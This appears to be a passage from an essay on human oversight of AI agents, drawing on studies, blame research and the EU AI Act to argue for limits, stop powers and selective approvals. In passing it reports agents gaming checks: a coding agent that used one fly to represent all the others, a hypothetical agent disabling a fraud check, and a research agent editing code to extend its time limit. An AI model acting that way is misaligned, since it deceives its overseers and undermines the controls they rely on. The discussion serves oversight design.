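The engineer can fairly answer for the agent's actions only if she was in a position to oversee them. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) break oversight into four parts: knowledge of what the agent can and can't do, observation of what it is doing, control over how it works, and the chance to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three. For example, a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. In the systems that Passi and Singh examined, companies put the most effort into intervention and some into control. They neglected knowledge and observation, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

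Some of the evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed separately and then average across the flies. The agent produced a tidy file whose numbers fell within the permitted error, and the team at first counted the run as a success. When they examined the agent's working, they found that it had used one fly, which happened to move at about the average speed, to represent all the others.

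An engineer who checks only whether payments work again could miss something similar. The agent might have restored them by switching off the fraud check. She could find this out by reading what the agent did, but that takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

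Passi and Singh therefore recommend showing the few signs that let a person recognise a failure while she can still act. The laboratory's lead researcher used one such sign to check an analysis of how flies walk. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted both and checked whether the two lines moved in opposite phase. If they didn't, something earlier in the analysis was wrong. In the shop, a graph of orders received and payments taken might work, because the two should rise and fall together whatever the agent has changed.

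Researchers can miss an error when a plot looks right. The laboratory uses one programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The legs still alternate on the plot. This fieldwork covers one laboratory, where researchers examined set tasks after the agent had finished. Nobody there had to take over a live system, where an engineer would have the same difficulty spotting errors and less time to do it.

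Neogi and colleagues describe a simulation of monitoring during work at a drone delivery service, in which five aircraft made sixty flights in a day and one had a failing battery. The researchers varied how thoroughly the responsible controllers checked work that others had the authority to do. No form of checking was perfect, and its accuracy varied a great deal with who had which information and when the check took place. Checking also added to everyone's work, and when the workload rose, checks came too late to help. This is easy to overlook because, in the model, a controller who delays his own task causes immediate effects, but a skipped check does no visible harm on a day when nothing is wrong. Airlines deal with this by making cross-checks an explicit duty.

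### How people share out blame and credit

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in cars that a person and a machine drove together. When only one had made a mistake, people put more blame on that one, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had, people blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers warn that the public may react too weakly to faults in the automated part of shared-control cars.

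This pattern is bad for the engineer, because a collision in the shop often involves two imperfect decisions. Suppose she took region B's database offline without checking whether customers were on their way there, and the agent moved the customers without checking for repairs. If her colleagues judge as Awad's participants did, their review will focus on her. They may be fairer, since they know the system, while the participants were outsiders reading short descriptions of car crashes. Setting both logs side by side and asking the same questions about each decision would at least make the comparison explicit.

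People who work with a machine can instead hold it responsible for the result. In *Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006), people worked with a robot in a laboratory. When the robot had more autonomy, they gave it more of the credit and blame, and gave less of both to themselves and the other people involved. If engineers respond to agents in the same way, someone who thinks of a repair as the agent's may check it less carefully and learn less from a success she feels she had no part in. The experiment is twenty years old and used a simple robot, so the size of the effect with today's agents is unknown.

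*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of earlier research, links such disputes to how work was divided at the start. When a system's design leaves it unclear who decides, coordination suffers and people lose track of what is going on. The review also describes an "accountability gap", in which nobody can say who is responsible for an error the AI caused. It offers no new data, but the sequence it describes fits the Kiro dispute, in which Amazon blamed user error and others blamed the agent.

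### What European law requires

The EU AI Act divides the duty of oversight between two parties. One is the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, and which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the text published by the European Commission, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to decide not to use it, to override or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

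Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer, which uses the system, must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. These requirements are close to Flemisch and colleagues' conditions, and naming an engineer who has no working "approve" button would be hard to reconcile with them. The list doesn't include time, so it is debatable whether an overseer with forty changes to read in ten minutes has enough "support".

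When an AI system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anybody acts on it. National or EU law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate.

Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed both articles without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The listed uses include employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly,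 though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Suppliers of AI agents will want to know whether replacing only an agent's AI model counts as a significant change.

The amendments also narrow the duties somewhat. The Commission may limit Article 14 for certain products where another law gives equal protection, and it must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. This power doesn't cover the deployer's duty to assign competent people. AI in machinery will come mainly under the separate machinery rules, and the Commission must add matching requirements to them.

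None of this will apply to most agents that repair online services. An online shop isn't on the list of high-risk uses. For critical infrastructure, the list covers AI used as a safety component. The amended act excludes systems used solely for things like performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. So an agent that keeps a power company's website fast is probably exempt, but one whose mistake could cut off a hospital's electricity probably isn't.

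Article 14 is still a reasonable standard for the shop to adopt voluntarily, but it would need additions. The article describes a person who watches a system, whereas the shop's engineer also makes changes. It doesn't require that the agent be told what she is doing, and that information was missing in most of the shop's collisions. Its requirement for a stop "in a safe state" is worth copying exactly. When the agent holds the lease on region B and the engineer wants it, the gateway should let her order the agent to finish or undo its current step and then give her the lease, rather than refuse her outright.

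*Recital 73*, which explains Article 14 of the act and is reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that, where appropriate, a system should have built-in constraints that it can't override itself. The worry that a system might try to do so is realistic. Passi and Singh describe a test in which the company Sakana AI set a time limit on experiments run by an automated research agent. When experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making them faster.

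### Can people keep up with the approvals?

Every position that relies on human judgement faces an objection about scale. In SiliconANGLE, Bloomberg argues that human approval is bound to fail once a company uses many agents. Besides approval fatigue, he points to reviewers who have no power to change anything, dashboards that hide the details reviewers need, and agents that act in seconds while people need time to meet. He also rejects the usual remedies, such as mandatory delays and more reviewers, because a business that bought agents for speed will eventually remove whatever slows them down. He gives no data. Passi and Singh add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users become complacent.

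A company can catch more of the serious errors by asking for fewer approvals. Suppose a shop's agents propose 400 changes a day, one in a hundred of them wrong, and a person needs two minutes to read one properly. Reading them all would take more than thirteen hours, so the engineer clicks through them and catches perhaps one error in ten. Now suppose that 20 of the 400 changes are irreversible, such as deleting a table. On average, one of these is wrong every five days, and if she clicks through everything, a wrong one gets past her every five or six days. If she reads only those 20, which takes 40 minutes, and catches four errors in five, one gets past her every 25 days. She no longer catches any errors among the other 380 changes, but she was catching only about one every two or three days, and the shop can undo those changes.

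This depends on sorting the changes correctly. At PocketOS, nobody knew that the token the agent found could delete live data. The shop should therefore use software that sorts changes by what each command would do, and should treat anything unfamiliar as irreversible. The agent shouldn't do the sorting, because it would then decide when a person gets a say.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) answers the objection differently. It proposes that rules on oversight require reviewers to demonstrate that they can override the system, where many now require only that a reviewer be present. It also recommends, as Mitchell and colleagues do, that staff practise without the AI. Planting errors, as Bara recommends, could test whether reviewers can override the system. None of these measures reduces the number of proposals, though, and a fully competent reviewer still needs thirteen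 hours to read 400 of them.

Bloomberg proposes reversing the relationship, so that people run the process and use automation inside it, and no agent makes a decision that affects the business. He suggests testing any arrangement by whether it will still work as agents become faster, more powerful and cheaper. His proposal does badly on that test. The better agents become at repairs, the more a company loses by forbidding them to act, and by his own account the business usually wins that argument. The shop's agent would also have to stop adding servers, although it does this well and anyone can undo the change.

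Giving everyone the power to stop an agent scales better than requiring approval, because stopping takes one person a moment, while approving takes somebody's attention every time. Bloomberg also recommends giving everyone this power, citing the manufacturing practice of jidoka, in which any worker who sees a defect can halt production. But a halt is safe only if the system can wait. The aircraft over Überlingen could not, and neither can a database whose disk is filling up. For each kind of change, the organization needs to know what the system will do after a stop and have a harmless fallback ready, such as putting new customers in a queue.

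People can also decide earlier, by setting limits before the agent starts. A manager who spends an afternoon deciding that agents may attach disk space without asking, but may never delete a table, settles thousands of later cases. This is the only human decision here that doesn't take more work as the number of agents grows. Annett and Giordano expect human authority to move in this direction as autonomy increases, and they worry that people will no longer deliberate at the moment of action. That loss matters in cases the limits didn't foresee. At 02:27, with the engineer asleep and the lock still on, the limit lets the agent attach the space, and the manager who set it answers for that. If the extra space isn't enough and somebody has to break the lock, the colleague who answers the telephone has to read the engineer's notes and decide, because a limit set in advance can't settle whether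 her repair was half finished. The shop should therefore give him in advance the right to break the lock, and judge his decision by what he could have known at that hour.
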